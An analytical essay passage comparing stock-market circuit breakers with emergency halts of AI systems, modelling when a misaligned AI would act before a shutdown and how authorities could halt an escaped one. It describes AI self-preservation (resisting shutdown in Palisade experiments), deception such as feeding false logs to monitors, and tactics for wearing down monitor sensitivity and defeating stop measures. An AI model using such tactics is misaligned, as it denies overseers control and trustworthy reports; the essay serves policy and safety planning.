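Jumps became more likely as the trigger came closer. Jian and colleagues found no such link in an earlier period when the index moved by a similar amount with no breaker in place. This comparison is the strongest part of their case, because it separates fear of the halt from fear of a falling market. However, ten jumps is a small sample, and the study excluded everything after the first halt on each day, so its results do not cover the rapid fall from 5 to 7 per cent.

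However, if the gap between 5 and 7 per cent itself pulled prices down, an index that had fallen 5 per cent should tend to keep falling. A regression on minute-by-minute data for the whole of 2015 shows no such tendency. The data contain 33 spells with the index beyond 5 per cent, about 1,770 minutes in all. Some Chinese economists concluded that critics had blamed the breaker unfairly and that the country still needed one.

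The 2015 result cannot rule out the breaker as a cause of the one-minute collapse on 7 January, though, because no breaker existed in 2015 and traders had no closure to escape. It does provide a baseline, and because that baseline shows no momentum, the collapse looks more like an effect of the rule.

A halt can also pull prices upwards. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of Chinese shares that hit their individual price ceilings while the market as a whole was collapsing. It found that, by one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold once the index was within 3 per cent of the market-wide trigger, presumably because some buyers were also rushing to trade before the halt.

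### American and European evidence

American exchanges have halted the whole market on five days. One was 27 October 1997, when the triggers were still set in points of the Dow Jones index. A fall of 350 points, about 4.5 per cent, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and at 3:30 the fall reached the next trigger, 550 points, which closed the market early. Jian and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Goldstein and Kavajecz of trading on the New York Stock Exchange that month, and its results also fit a magnet effect. Regulators later switched to percentages and set the triggers much further apart.

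The other four halts came in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and none led to a second.

| Day | First trigger | Second trigger | Time from reopening to second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | about 7.1% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | under 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | about 1 minute |
| US, 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | 7% | 13% | never reached |

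A narrow gap is easier to cross for any reason, so the table does not prove that traders were rushing to sell, but it suggests that setting a first halt close to a much more severe one is poor design. On 16 March 2020 the index closed 12 per cent down, only a point short of the second level, but the fall took the whole day.

Opinions differ on whether the 2020 halts had a magnet effect. Laura Kodres of MIT wrote soon afterwards, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. She took this as a sign of the effect but conceded that nobody could yet say what would have happened without the rule. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run the breakers, reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders instead tended to hold back just before the halts.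 The exchanges and a group of large trading firms concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

The question is hard to settle because on three of the four days traders had less than six minutes to rush to sell before the halt. According to the working group's timeline, the index's fall reached 7 per cent at 9:34 a.m. on 9 March, at 9:35 on 12 March and one second after the 9:30 opening on 16 March. Futures had already fallen to their limits overnight. Only 18 March, when the index slid for two hours before the halt, allows a proper look at how traders behave as the trigger nears.

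Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month and found that price movements sped up before the halts, but trading volume fell in most cases. This may reconcile the two camps. One explanation is that buyers withdrew because nobody wanted to be the last to buy before the market closed. Prices can then fall towards a trigger even if sellers aren't rushing.

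Near misses provide far more data than halts. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested their theory's predictions on actual trading. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they measured how far the S&P 500 was from the nearest trigger at each moment between 2013 and 2020 and compared this with trading in a heavily used futures contract. Volatility and volume rose as the index neared the trigger, and volatility rose faster the closer it got. But big falls also raise volatility on their own, so it is hard to isolate how much of the increase the rule caused.

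In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two European exchanges and found no magnet effect. These interruptions paused trading in single shares, which gives a trader much less to fear than a closed market. In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe the overall evidence as mixed and point out that most of it concerns individual shares or futures because market-wide halts are so rare.

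The magnet effect is probably real when a halt is severe, close and certain, as in China, and small or absent when a halt is short. It is not a decisive argument against halts. The 2017 model left out the market failures that a breaker is meant to correct, so in that model a breaker could only do damage. In the later abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) reprints, Chen and his co-authors conclude that a breaker can lower or raise overall welfare, depending on whether people trade mostly to share risk or mostly to speculate irrationally.

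Several economists have suggested triggers that would give traders less reason to act before a halt. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) calculate in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* that a halt tied to volatility would attract prices less than one tied to a price level. Subrahmanyam argued in 1995 that traders may be less inclined to rush if officials decide when to halt, since officials can then take more information into account. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, and that he saw no obvious sign of this in March 2020.

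### An AI that expects a halt

The trader's problem carries over to a misaligned AI that wants to do something its operators would stop. Let *s*₀ be its chance of success if it acts now and *s*₁ its chance if it waits, for example until it has gained more access or more trust. Let *q* be the probability that a halt comes first. Waiting succeeds only if no halt comes and the later attempt then works, so the AI waits only if

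(1 − *q*) × *s*₁ > *s*₀

Suppose *s*₀ = 0.1 and *s*₁ = 0.4. With a slow emergency regime and *q* = 0.5, the AI's chance of success if it waits is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is higher than its 0.1 chance if it acts at once, so it waits. If the authorities speed up the regime until *q* = 0.8, the chance from waiting falls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the AI acts at once.

| Probability that a halt comes first | Chance if it waits | Chance if it acts now | What it does | Its chance of success |
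|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Waits | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Waits | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Acts now | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Acts now | 0.10 |

So the faster halt provokes an attempt that would otherwise have come later or never, but it also halves the AI's chance of success. The AI acts early because the regime has ruined its better option. Someone who saw only the early attempt might blame the regime for it, as many people in China blamed the breaker.

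Once *q* passes 0.75 in the table, the AI acts immediately and improving the halt further achieves nothing, because the AI's chance of success stays at *s*₀. An emergency power cannot lower *s*₀, since it does nothing until somebody uses it. *s*₀ depends on what the AI can reach when nobody suspects it, such as the open internet, other companies' machines or the records of its own actions. Everyday restrictions on that access can lower *s*₀, so they work best together with emergency powers. If the developer cut *s*₀ from 0.1 to 0.02, an AI facing *q* = 0.8 would go back to waiting, with a chance of 0.08, and improving the halt would again reduce that chance until *q* reached 0.95.

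### When provoking an early attempt is a bad bargain

The chance of success is not the only thing that matters, because a failed attempt can do harm too. In a stock market the rush is itself the damage, and it makes little difference to anyone else whether a given seller gets out in time. Suppose that a successful attempt by the AI does 100 units of harm, a failed one does *F*, and a halt that comes before any attempt does none. With *q* = 0.5 the AI waits. It succeeds with probability 0.2, fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise never gets to try. With *q* = 0.8 it acts now, succeeding with probability 0.1 and failing with probability 0.9. The expected harm is

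slower halt: 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × *F* = 20 + 0.3*F*

faster halt: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × *F* = 10 + 0.9*F*

The faster halt is worse if *F* is above 16.7, that is, if a failed attempt does more than about a sixth of the harm of a successful one. If success means that people permanently lose control of the AI, hardly any failure would be that bad, and the faster halt is clearly worth having. It may not be for smaller aims, because an agent that breaks into another company while trying to cheat on a test can do as much damage when it fails as when it succeeds.

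The sum leaves out the benefit of learning from failure. If somebody notices an early attempt by a weaker system, people can learn from it with less harm than from a late attempt by a stronger one.

The inequality also assumes that the AI has a reason to act. As far as anyone knows, most systems have no forbidden plan for *s*₀ and *s*₁ to describe, so a faster halt doesn't change their behaviour. But an unfinished task can be reason enough. The models that interfered with a shutdown in Palisade's experiments still had maths problems to solve. An AI that is told it will be shut down before it finishes a task has much the same incentive to act early as a trader who still has shares to sell before a trading halt. The simplest precaution is to make sure that stopping counts as a proper way to end the task.

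Another assumption is that the AI knows *q*. In fact it acts on its own estimate, and the real probability determines what happens.

| Real probability of a halt | The AI believes 0.5 and waits | The AI believes 0.8 and acts now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The AI is less likely to succeed if it misjudges the speed of a halt in either direction. Keeping a fast halt secret lowers its chance of success slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08, and avoids provoking an attempt. Exaggerating the speed of a slow halt lowers it more, from 0.20 to 0.10, but only by provoking an attempt, and the bluff works only until the first emergency. The July agents got both kinds of estimate wrong. They prepared for a scorer that did not exist and were surprised when their runs ended.

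Estimates also change as events unfold. In China, after the 5 per cent halt, every trader knew that closure was two points away. A graduated response to an AI emergency, which Lieu's bill would allow, could have the same effect. If the first step leaves the system able to act, it mainly raises the system's estimate of *q*. Officials would do better to start with whatever reduces *s*₀ most, such as cutting the system's outside connections, even if that is more disruptive than a warning. Other copies of the model, and other companies' models if they can read the news, would infer from one shutdown that their own was more likely, as traders inferred from the first halt that closure was near.

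### Giving the AI a reason to wait in peace

Much of *q* comes from routine changes to models rather than emergencies. Developers routinely retire, retrain and replace models, and a misaligned AI would lose its chance to act just as surely in a scheduled upgrade as in a crisis. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) builds on this point. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work better than people and can carry out long plans. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that overlaps by 80 per cent, so the owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist first. Its resistance gives people, and eventually governments, more reason to destroy it.

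Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to attack whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. With invented payoffs, humans' first and the AI's second, it looks like this:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whichever column the AI chooses, humans gain one point by attacking, and the same holds for the AI in either row.

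Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects shutdown has little more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down would not help much either. People could withdraw it as soon as the AI became more capable, so the AI could not rely on it. Such a right also benefits one side only at the other's expense. A peace treaty would be unenforceable, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue.

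Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People could then offer an AI computing power for its own projects in exchange for, say, a cure for a cancer. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off, and a long series of deals could be worth far more than winning a conflict that ends the trade. They suggest that trade may keep peace between countries in the same way.

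In the table, trade adds some amount *g* to both payoffs when both sides stay peaceful. If the AI thinks people will stay peaceful with probability *p*, peace is worth (3 + *g*)*p* to it and attack is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. It prefers peace when

*p* > 1/*g*

If trade is worth 5, the AI has to believe that people are more than 20 per cent likely to keep the peace. If trade is worth 2, it has to be more than 50 per cent sure, and if trade is worth 1 or less, no degree of trust is enough. Mutual attack remains stable in every case, because neither side gains by being peaceful alone. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea".

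The outcome therefore depends on how much people would have to offer. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that human work will lose its value by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by specialising even when one of them is better at everything. The principle shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land, power stations and computers, which is the comparison an AI able to win would be making.

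Trade could also delay the danger while making it greater. An AI that earns money and buys computing power has a higher *s*₁ every year. In the waiting inequality, peaceful trade gives the AI a better reason not to act today, as the proposal intends, but the AI could still act later, from a stronger position. Peace would then last only as long as further trade was worth more to the AI than its growing chance of winning.

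The argument also holds only if the AI expects to be around for the later deals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran for a limited time, though some did work that could benefit only other copies. Nobody has yet tested whether the prospect of a contract makes an AI less inclined to resist shutdown, and a test would have to rule out that the model was just giving the answer the experimenters hoped for.

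The case for AI property rights is useful to emergency planners even if they don't accept it. An AI's estimate of *p* depends on when people would shut it down. If the law allows a halt only for stated kinds of conduct, an AI that avoids that conduct has some reason to expect emergency authorities to leave it running. If officials may halt it for reasons it cannot know, it has less reason to expect that. Randomly drawn levels work against an opponent who creeps up to a fixed line, but they would also make peaceful conduct less rewarding unless they applied only to conduct that the rules already forbid.

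## Setting off the emergency response on purpose

An opponent can also gain by making the authorities halt something when there is no need to. The halt itself does damage, because passengers miss flights and hospitals or firms lose a service they rely on. It also makes the next alarm harder to believe. If the authorities then stop responding, they avoid further needless halts but may ignore a real danger.

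### Provocation

Political scientists who study terrorism call a related tactic provocation. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), list it among five strategies open to groups too weak to win by force. The group attacks, hoping the government will hit back indiscriminately and turn moderates against itself. For years Spain answered attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA with repressive measures against the Basque community, which mobilised many Basques who did not condone the attacks.

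A false alarm also works through the defender's own reaction, but its purpose may simply be to cause economic damage. Kydd and Walter would class this as attrition, in which a group tries to convince its enemy that carrying on will cost too much. They warn that a country helps such a campaign when it spends heavily on counterterrorism measures of doubtful use.

They argue that provocation works only against a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government that would never use indiscriminate force cannot be provoked into it, while one prepared to commit genocide would destroy the people the group hopes to win over. Democracies may be easier to provoke, because voters want visible action and the most precise measures, such as infiltrating a terrorist cell, are hidden from them. The best response is to strike the attackers while harming as few other people as possible, which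 takes good intelligence. Emergency regimes face much the same problem. An authority could avoid provocation by never halting anything, but then it would be useless. If it cannot tell where the danger lies, it has to halt everything.

### Airports closed by drones and balloons

On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer reported two drones at Gatwick, near London, and the airport closed its only runway. Staff prepared to reopen it several times the next day, but each time new sightings came in. LBC (2019) reported that the closure lasted 30 hours and disrupted 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers. *Gatwick’s December Drone Closure Cost Airlines $64.5 million* (Detrick, 2019) gives an estimated cost to airlines of £50 million, extrapolated from the £15 million that easyJet reported.

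Sussex Police concluded that somebody had deliberately flown two drones near the runway. They had 129 sightings, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible. The Washington Times (2019) reported that they believed the culprits had "detailed knowledge" of the airport. But they had no photograph or video of a drone, and their chief constable said some later sightings may have been of the police's own drones. They closed the case in September 2019 without charging anyone.

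The sightings had coincided with attempts to reopen the airport, so the police suspected an operator who could see the runway and was reacting to each attempt. Such an operator would be an adaptive adversary. But the same timing could arise without any drone, if people searched the sky hardest whenever the airport was about to reopen.

Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for about four hours on 22 September 2025 after people saw flying objects in its airspace. *Drohnenvorfälle an Flughäfen*, an overview by the consultancy airsight, counts 109 cancelled flights, 51 diversions and more than 20,000 affected passengers. Denmark's prime minister called that month's incidents the most serious hybrid attacks on the country's critical infrastructure so far. Hybrid attacks are hostile acts short of open war that the state behind them can deny.

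Nine months later the police closed their investigation without a suspect and said they could neither confirm nor rule out drones at the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). They were left with witness accounts and a few radar echoes they could not explain, Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026) reports. Other police districts had received more than 7,000 reports and confirmed none. The chief inspector, Søren Thomassen, admitted that the police had not stated their reservations clearly enough at the time, with an EU summit only days away (ABC Color's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026)).

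The Danish armed forces did conclude that drones had flown over military sites that month. Their review, Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), left out other authorities' investigations, which may explain part of the difference.

The first drone sighting on Munich Airport's grounds came at about 10:10 p.m. on 2 October 2025. Controllers began suspending flights at 10:18 and had closed both runways by 10:35, according to Munich Airport's *Press* (2025). Police helicopters found no drones, and flights resumed at 5 a.m. (Fortune, 2025). After more sightings the next night and early on 4 October, airlines cancelled about 170 of that Saturday's 1,000 or more take-offs and landings, Munich Airport reported. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said his government's "assumption" was that Russia was behind most of the drone flights over Germany (DW,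 2025). But the authorities could not establish who had flown the drones, what type they were or what they were for, according to The Insider's *Disruptions from unidentified drones cost German aviation industry close to €160 million*.

In 2025, drone reports led to 116 full or partial closures at German airports. The German Aerospace Center estimated the cost at €60 million or more, and up to €160 million with knock-on effects, or about €0.5 million to €1.4 million per closure. idowa's *Drohnen verursachen Millionenkosten an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026) reports an estimate of about €0.5 million for all of 2024, although the number of reported incidents did not quite double between the two years. Silicon Saxony's *DLR* (2026) explains that costs jump once long or repeated disruptions use up an airline network's spare capacity. Someone trying to do the most damage would therefore do better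 to close one busy hub repeatedly than several small airports once each.

In Lithuania the objects were undoubtedly real. From October 2025, balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly drifted into the flight paths at Vilnius. By 9 December, when the government declared a national emergency, airport closures had totalled about 60 hours and affected some 350 flights and 51,000 passengers. Lithuania called the balloons a hybrid attack, which Belarus denied. Smugglers gain nothing obvious from a closed airport, so if anyone wanted the closures, it was probably somebody who let the smuggling continue. Lithuania also shut its border with Belarus for about three weeks, and Belarus then kept Lithuanian lorries from going home. The border closure came closer to provocation in Kydd and Walter's sense, because Lithuania's own response hurt Lithuanian hauliers.

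Nobody has proved that anyone at Gatwick, Copenhagen, Munich or Vilnius was trying to close the airport. But anyone who wanted to close an airport could learn from these cases that a few sightings are enough, and that the police will probably not find the culprit.

An emergency halt can create a hazard even when the alarm is real. In August 2026 an employee at Leipzig/Halle airport brought down a drone carrying explosives and a detonator near Ukrainian transport aircraft. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, spoke of "foreign powers" (Abendzeitung's *Sprengstoff-Drohne am Flughafen* (2026)). The airport's closure made another aircraft break off its landing, and that aircraft then hit an unknown object, possibly a second drone, according to cash.ch's *US-Medien*.

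### False collision alerts

An attacker can set off a collision alert without flying anything, because the equipment acts on the radio signals it receives. Security researchers have triggered alerts in the laboratory with false signals. In January 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency judged that this was unlikely to happen outside a laboratory.

On 1 March 2025 several crews approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, received alerts about aircraft that were not there. A month earlier a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people. The false alerts were unintended. Senator Ted Cruz later said that the Navy and the Secret Service had caused them by testing counter-drone equipment on a similar radio frequency, although the aviation regulator had warned them against it.

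An opponent could use a false resolution advisory to move an aircraft off its cleared path and possibly closer to others. Crews who have had several false advisories may also hesitate over a real one.

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its computers. The control room shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in little more than an hour, under a company rule that lets staff stop work when they see a danger.

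The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had encrypted business computers. Investigators found no evidence that the group had reached the systems that move the fuel. The company could not know this when it shut the pipeline, and feared that the intrusion would spread. It restarted the pipeline five days later. By then, drivers had rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of filling stations had run dry.

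DarkSide wanted money, and Colonial paid about $4.4 million, some of which the Justice Department later recovered. The group said publicly that it did not mean to cause problems for society, and a fuel shortage that brought in the White House was probably bad for its business. But the episode shows how much an opponent might achieve without touching the machinery. The shutdown was sensible, because the company could not tell how far the intruders had got. Better monitoring of the boundary between the two networks might have let it keep the pipeline running.

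### How false alarms use up trust

Suppose a real danger is present on 1 day in 100, and a detector raises the alarm on 9 in 10 of those days. On days without danger it raises a false alarm 1 time in 100. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0189, or about 48 per cent

If an opponent raises the rate of false alarms to 1 day in 10, the probability becomes

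0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or about 8 per cent

An authority that needs to be 20 per cent confident before it acts will respond to alarms in the first case and ignore them in the second, although the detector still picks up nine dangers in ten. Confidence falls to 20 per cent once false alarms occur on about 3.6 days in 100, so the opponent does not have to raise them to 1 day in 10. Over 1,000 days, the opponent needs to add only 26 false alarms to the ten or so that occur anyway.

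The 20 per cent reflects the loss from a halt relative to the loss from an unanswered danger. If a halt causes a loss of 1 and an unanswered danger a loss of 5, a halt is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1 in 5. Over 1,000 days there are ten real dangers, and the detector misses one. The table gives total losses, assuming a halt prevents all the harm from a danger the detector catches.

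| Days with a false alarm, among those without danger | Loss if the authority responds to every alarm | Loss if it ignores every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24 | 50 |
| 3.6 in 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 113 | 50 |

An authority that keeps responding at the highest rate loses 89 more than it did before the opponent interfered. If it gives up, it loses 26 more than before, which is the full amount the detector used to save it.

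This arithmetic keeps the chance of danger at 1 in 100 whatever the opponent does, so it treats the real danger as passive. An opponent who spends months wearing down trust may be preparing a real attack, so a run of false alarms can be evidence of danger. At the highest rate of false alarms, the authority should still respond if the run raises its estimate of the danger from 1 day in 100 to about 2.7 days in 100. An authority that gets used to false alarms and stops responding is making the mistake such an opponent wants. But the run may also come from people who only want the closures, or nobody may be causing it on purpose.

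### Halting an AI service

An authority that halted a widely used AI model would cut off everyone who relies on it, such as a hospital that uses it to summarise patients' records or a firm that uses it to run customer service. Security teams also use such models to find and repair flaws in software, so an attacker who got their model halted just before an intrusion would weaken their defences as well as disrupt other users.

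A hostile state, a competitor or a criminal group could want such a halt. The conduct triggers in Lieu's bill have no minimum size, so an outsider would not need to make a deployed model dangerous. They might coax it into something that looks like sabotaging a shutdown or hiding its intentions, and then publish the record. Officials could decline to act, but voters would want to see them do something, as Kydd and Walter observe of democracies. If the alarm turned out to be false, the hospitals and firms that had lost the service would have good reason to lobby for a weaker law.

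A misaligned AI might benefit more from the loss of trust. If a developer uses one model to monitor another, the monitored model could fill its work with harmless oddities until staff got tired of checking them and made the monitor less sensitive. The July agents are no precedent for this, since they had nothing to gain from drawing attention to themselves. But their case shows that a correct alert may not be enough, since OpenAI let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. It is unclear whether earlier false alerts influenced that decision.

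Nobody knows how often an AI system will escape control, so the 1 in 100 is only an illustration. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, only about 8 per cent of alarms would be genuine even without an opponent. The possible harm is also much larger than in the example. If an unanswered danger does 100 times as much harm as a halt, the authority should act at 1 per cent confidence, and it should respond to every alarm even at the highest rate of false alarms. It would then keep its protection, but the opponent could cause a damaging halt at any time. An authority that fears a worse danger should act on weaker evidence, which makes it easier for an opponent to trigger a halt that harms the authority's own side.

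### Replies, and what they cost in speed

Authorities can start with a narrower halt. On a Saturday in late May 2026, Munich airport closed completely for an hour after two pilots reported a drone, and about 20 arriving aircraft had to divert (ZDFheute's *München*). When a pilot reported something suspicious on a later Sunday, the airport stopped take-offs for about 45 minutes but let aircraft land (Süddeutsche Zeitung's *„Verdächtige Wahrnehmung“*). Police found nothing either time. For an AI service, the narrower step might be to cut off one customer's access or the model's internet connection, which the graduated orders in Lieu's bill would allow.

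In the example, suppose a narrow step costs 0.2 instead of 1 and prevents half of the harm (2.5). It is worth taking when the probability of danger is above 0.2 ÷ 2.5, or 8 per cent, so an authority could still justify it at the highest rate of false alarms. The drawback is that when the danger is real, the other half of the harm continues until somebody orders the full halt. The first step can also act as a warning, as the 5 per cent halt did for traders in China.

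An authority needs less confidence to order a halt if the halt costs less. Halving the cost of a full halt in the example lowers the threshold from 20 to 10 per cent, which is still above 8 per cent. The cost would have to fall by nearly 60 per cent to justify responding to every alarm. To reduce it, hospitals could keep a second supplier ready and rehearse working without the model. These preparations cost money but don't delay the halt, provided hospitals can switch after it. If officials have to wait until every hospital has switched, the slowest hospital determines when the halt can begin. Exempting hospitals would avoid the wait but leave the system running there.

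A second measurement helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose the authority acts only when two detectors agree, and each detector catches nine dangers in ten. Suppose also that the opponent has raised the first detector's false alarm rate to 1 in 10.

| The second detector | Probability that a joint alarm is genuine |
|---|---|
| Still gives false alarms 1 time in 100, independently of the first | 89% |
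| Also gives them 1 time in 10, but independently | 45% |
| Fooled by the same trick every time | 8% |

Many of the 109 credible witnesses at Gatwick knew that other people had seen drones, so their reports were not independent. The same problem could arise if a company used two copies of one model as monitors. Even with independent detectors, requiring both to agree means missing more dangers. If each catches 90 per cent, both will catch only 81 per cent.

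Waiting for the second detector also takes time, which pilots don't have when a resolution advisory leaves them only seconds. But the authority can halt on the first alarm and use the second measurement to decide whether to continue the halt, as Munich did in May when it reopened after police searched the grounds with a helicopter. This doesn't slow the response, but every false alarm still causes a short halt. The authority also needs a rule for when to stop looking. At Gatwick, new reports kept arriving, so the airport had no clear point to declare the danger over.

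Penalties do not slow the response, because they are imposed afterwards. Flying a drone over a German airport can bring up to 10 years in prison. Euronews (2025) reported in September that police had caught four drone pilots that year, according to Frankfurt airport's operator. Penalties can deter hobbyists and perhaps smugglers, but they do little to deter a foreign state and do not deter an AI system.

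Penalties can also fall on the wrong people. Two days after the first drone sighting at Gatwick, police arrested a couple who lived nearby and had an interest in drones, then released them without charge. The police later paid them £200,000. Heavy penalties for false reports would also discourage honest witnesses, so a law on AI emergencies would do better to punish only people who knowingly fake evidence. Officials could also require accusers to identify themselves before a halt, which would make false reports riskier. But checking identities takes time, and the requirement might silence an employee who had seen something real and was afraid to give a name.

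## Disabling the detectors and the chain of command

An opponent who wants to avoid a halt could also disable the detector, or leave the people who read it unable or unwilling to act.

Engineers guard against passive hazards by adding safeguards, and they often estimate the combined strength by assuming that each one fails independently. Suppose a regime has four safeguards and each fails in 1 emergency in 10. The probability that all four fail together is then

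0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 emergencies

Safeguards can also fail together without an opponent. On the night of the 2002 mid-air collision over southern Germany, maintenance at the Zurich control centre had put both the visual warning of converging aircraft and the main telephone line out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens but could not get through by phone. Engineers call the loss of several safeguards to a single cause a common-cause failure. An opponent looks for weaknesses that several safeguards share, while accidents expose them only occasionally.

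If an opponent can make each of four safeguards fail with probability 0.7, and the attempts are independent, all four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If all four depend on one administrator's account, taking over that account may be enough to disable them all. The probability is then 70 per cent, assuming the takeover is as likely to succeed as an attempt on a single safeguard.

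A small chance of an opponent therefore dominates the estimate. If 1 emergency in 100 involves one, the probability of total failure is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0025, or once in 400 emergencies

An opponent would cause about 96 per cent of those total failures, so officials who find every safeguard down at once should suspect an opponent, even if opponents are rare.

### Six steps to stop an escaped AI

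*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American officials could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It arranges the possible responses in six steps, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Step | Who takes it | Why it might fail |
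|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
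| Force network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Officials must reach many private firms, and one missed connection is enough |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues see early signs of trouble with the first two steps. AI agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and some have used credentials their operators did not know about.

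Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The developer has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments from them. The firm's monitoring detects none of this because the agent supplies it with false logs. The duty in Lieu's bill to keep a system stoppable would help here only if it covered versions that customers alter and run themselves.

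The last step matters only when the earlier ones have failed. Colgan and colleagues list four ways this could happen:

- the developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons
- the developer is unable to act, because the AI is operating on its own
- the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it
- nobody can agree quickly enough that people have lost control.

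A capable AI could cause each of these by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or by falsifying the information they see. Colgan and colleagues therefore describe all four occurring together as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

One failure among the four may be enough to defeat all the earlier steps. If it always were, those steps would fail by chance in 34 per cent of emergencies (1 − 0.9⁴), and against the opponent in 99 per cent (1 − 0.3⁴). The true figures lie somewhere between these and the figures for all four failing together, because a data centre operator can still act when a developer refuses. Officials might therefore need the last step fairly often even without an opponent.

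Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and a court order could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere.

The finding applies to moderately dangerous systems on hardware that officials can find. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside, and Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power probably would not work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it. Even finding the hardware may be hard, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it could run at more sites, including smaller ones.

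According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it does not reverse what the AI has already done elsewhere. An effective stop may require several companies to act at several sites at once, and existing legal instruments do not mention servers, hardware or the power supply. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but not how to carry out that decision.

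### Data centres that ran on without the grid

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the United States, has had several such events. Awesome Capital's *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026) reports that a transmission line fault took about 70 facilities off the grid in July 2024, and that about 40 switched to backup generators after another fault in February 2025. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* reports that a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, and that the data centres it served used backup power for several days.

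The fire is the closest of these to an ordered power cut. In the other two events, the data centres disconnected themselves from the grid. WSJ's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains that their equipment automatically switches to backup supplies when it detects a disturbance. It responds the same way whether the cause is a storm or a government trying to stop an AI, so a generator installed against a passive hazard defeats the halt. An order to cut the power would also have to cover the generators and their fuel deliveries.

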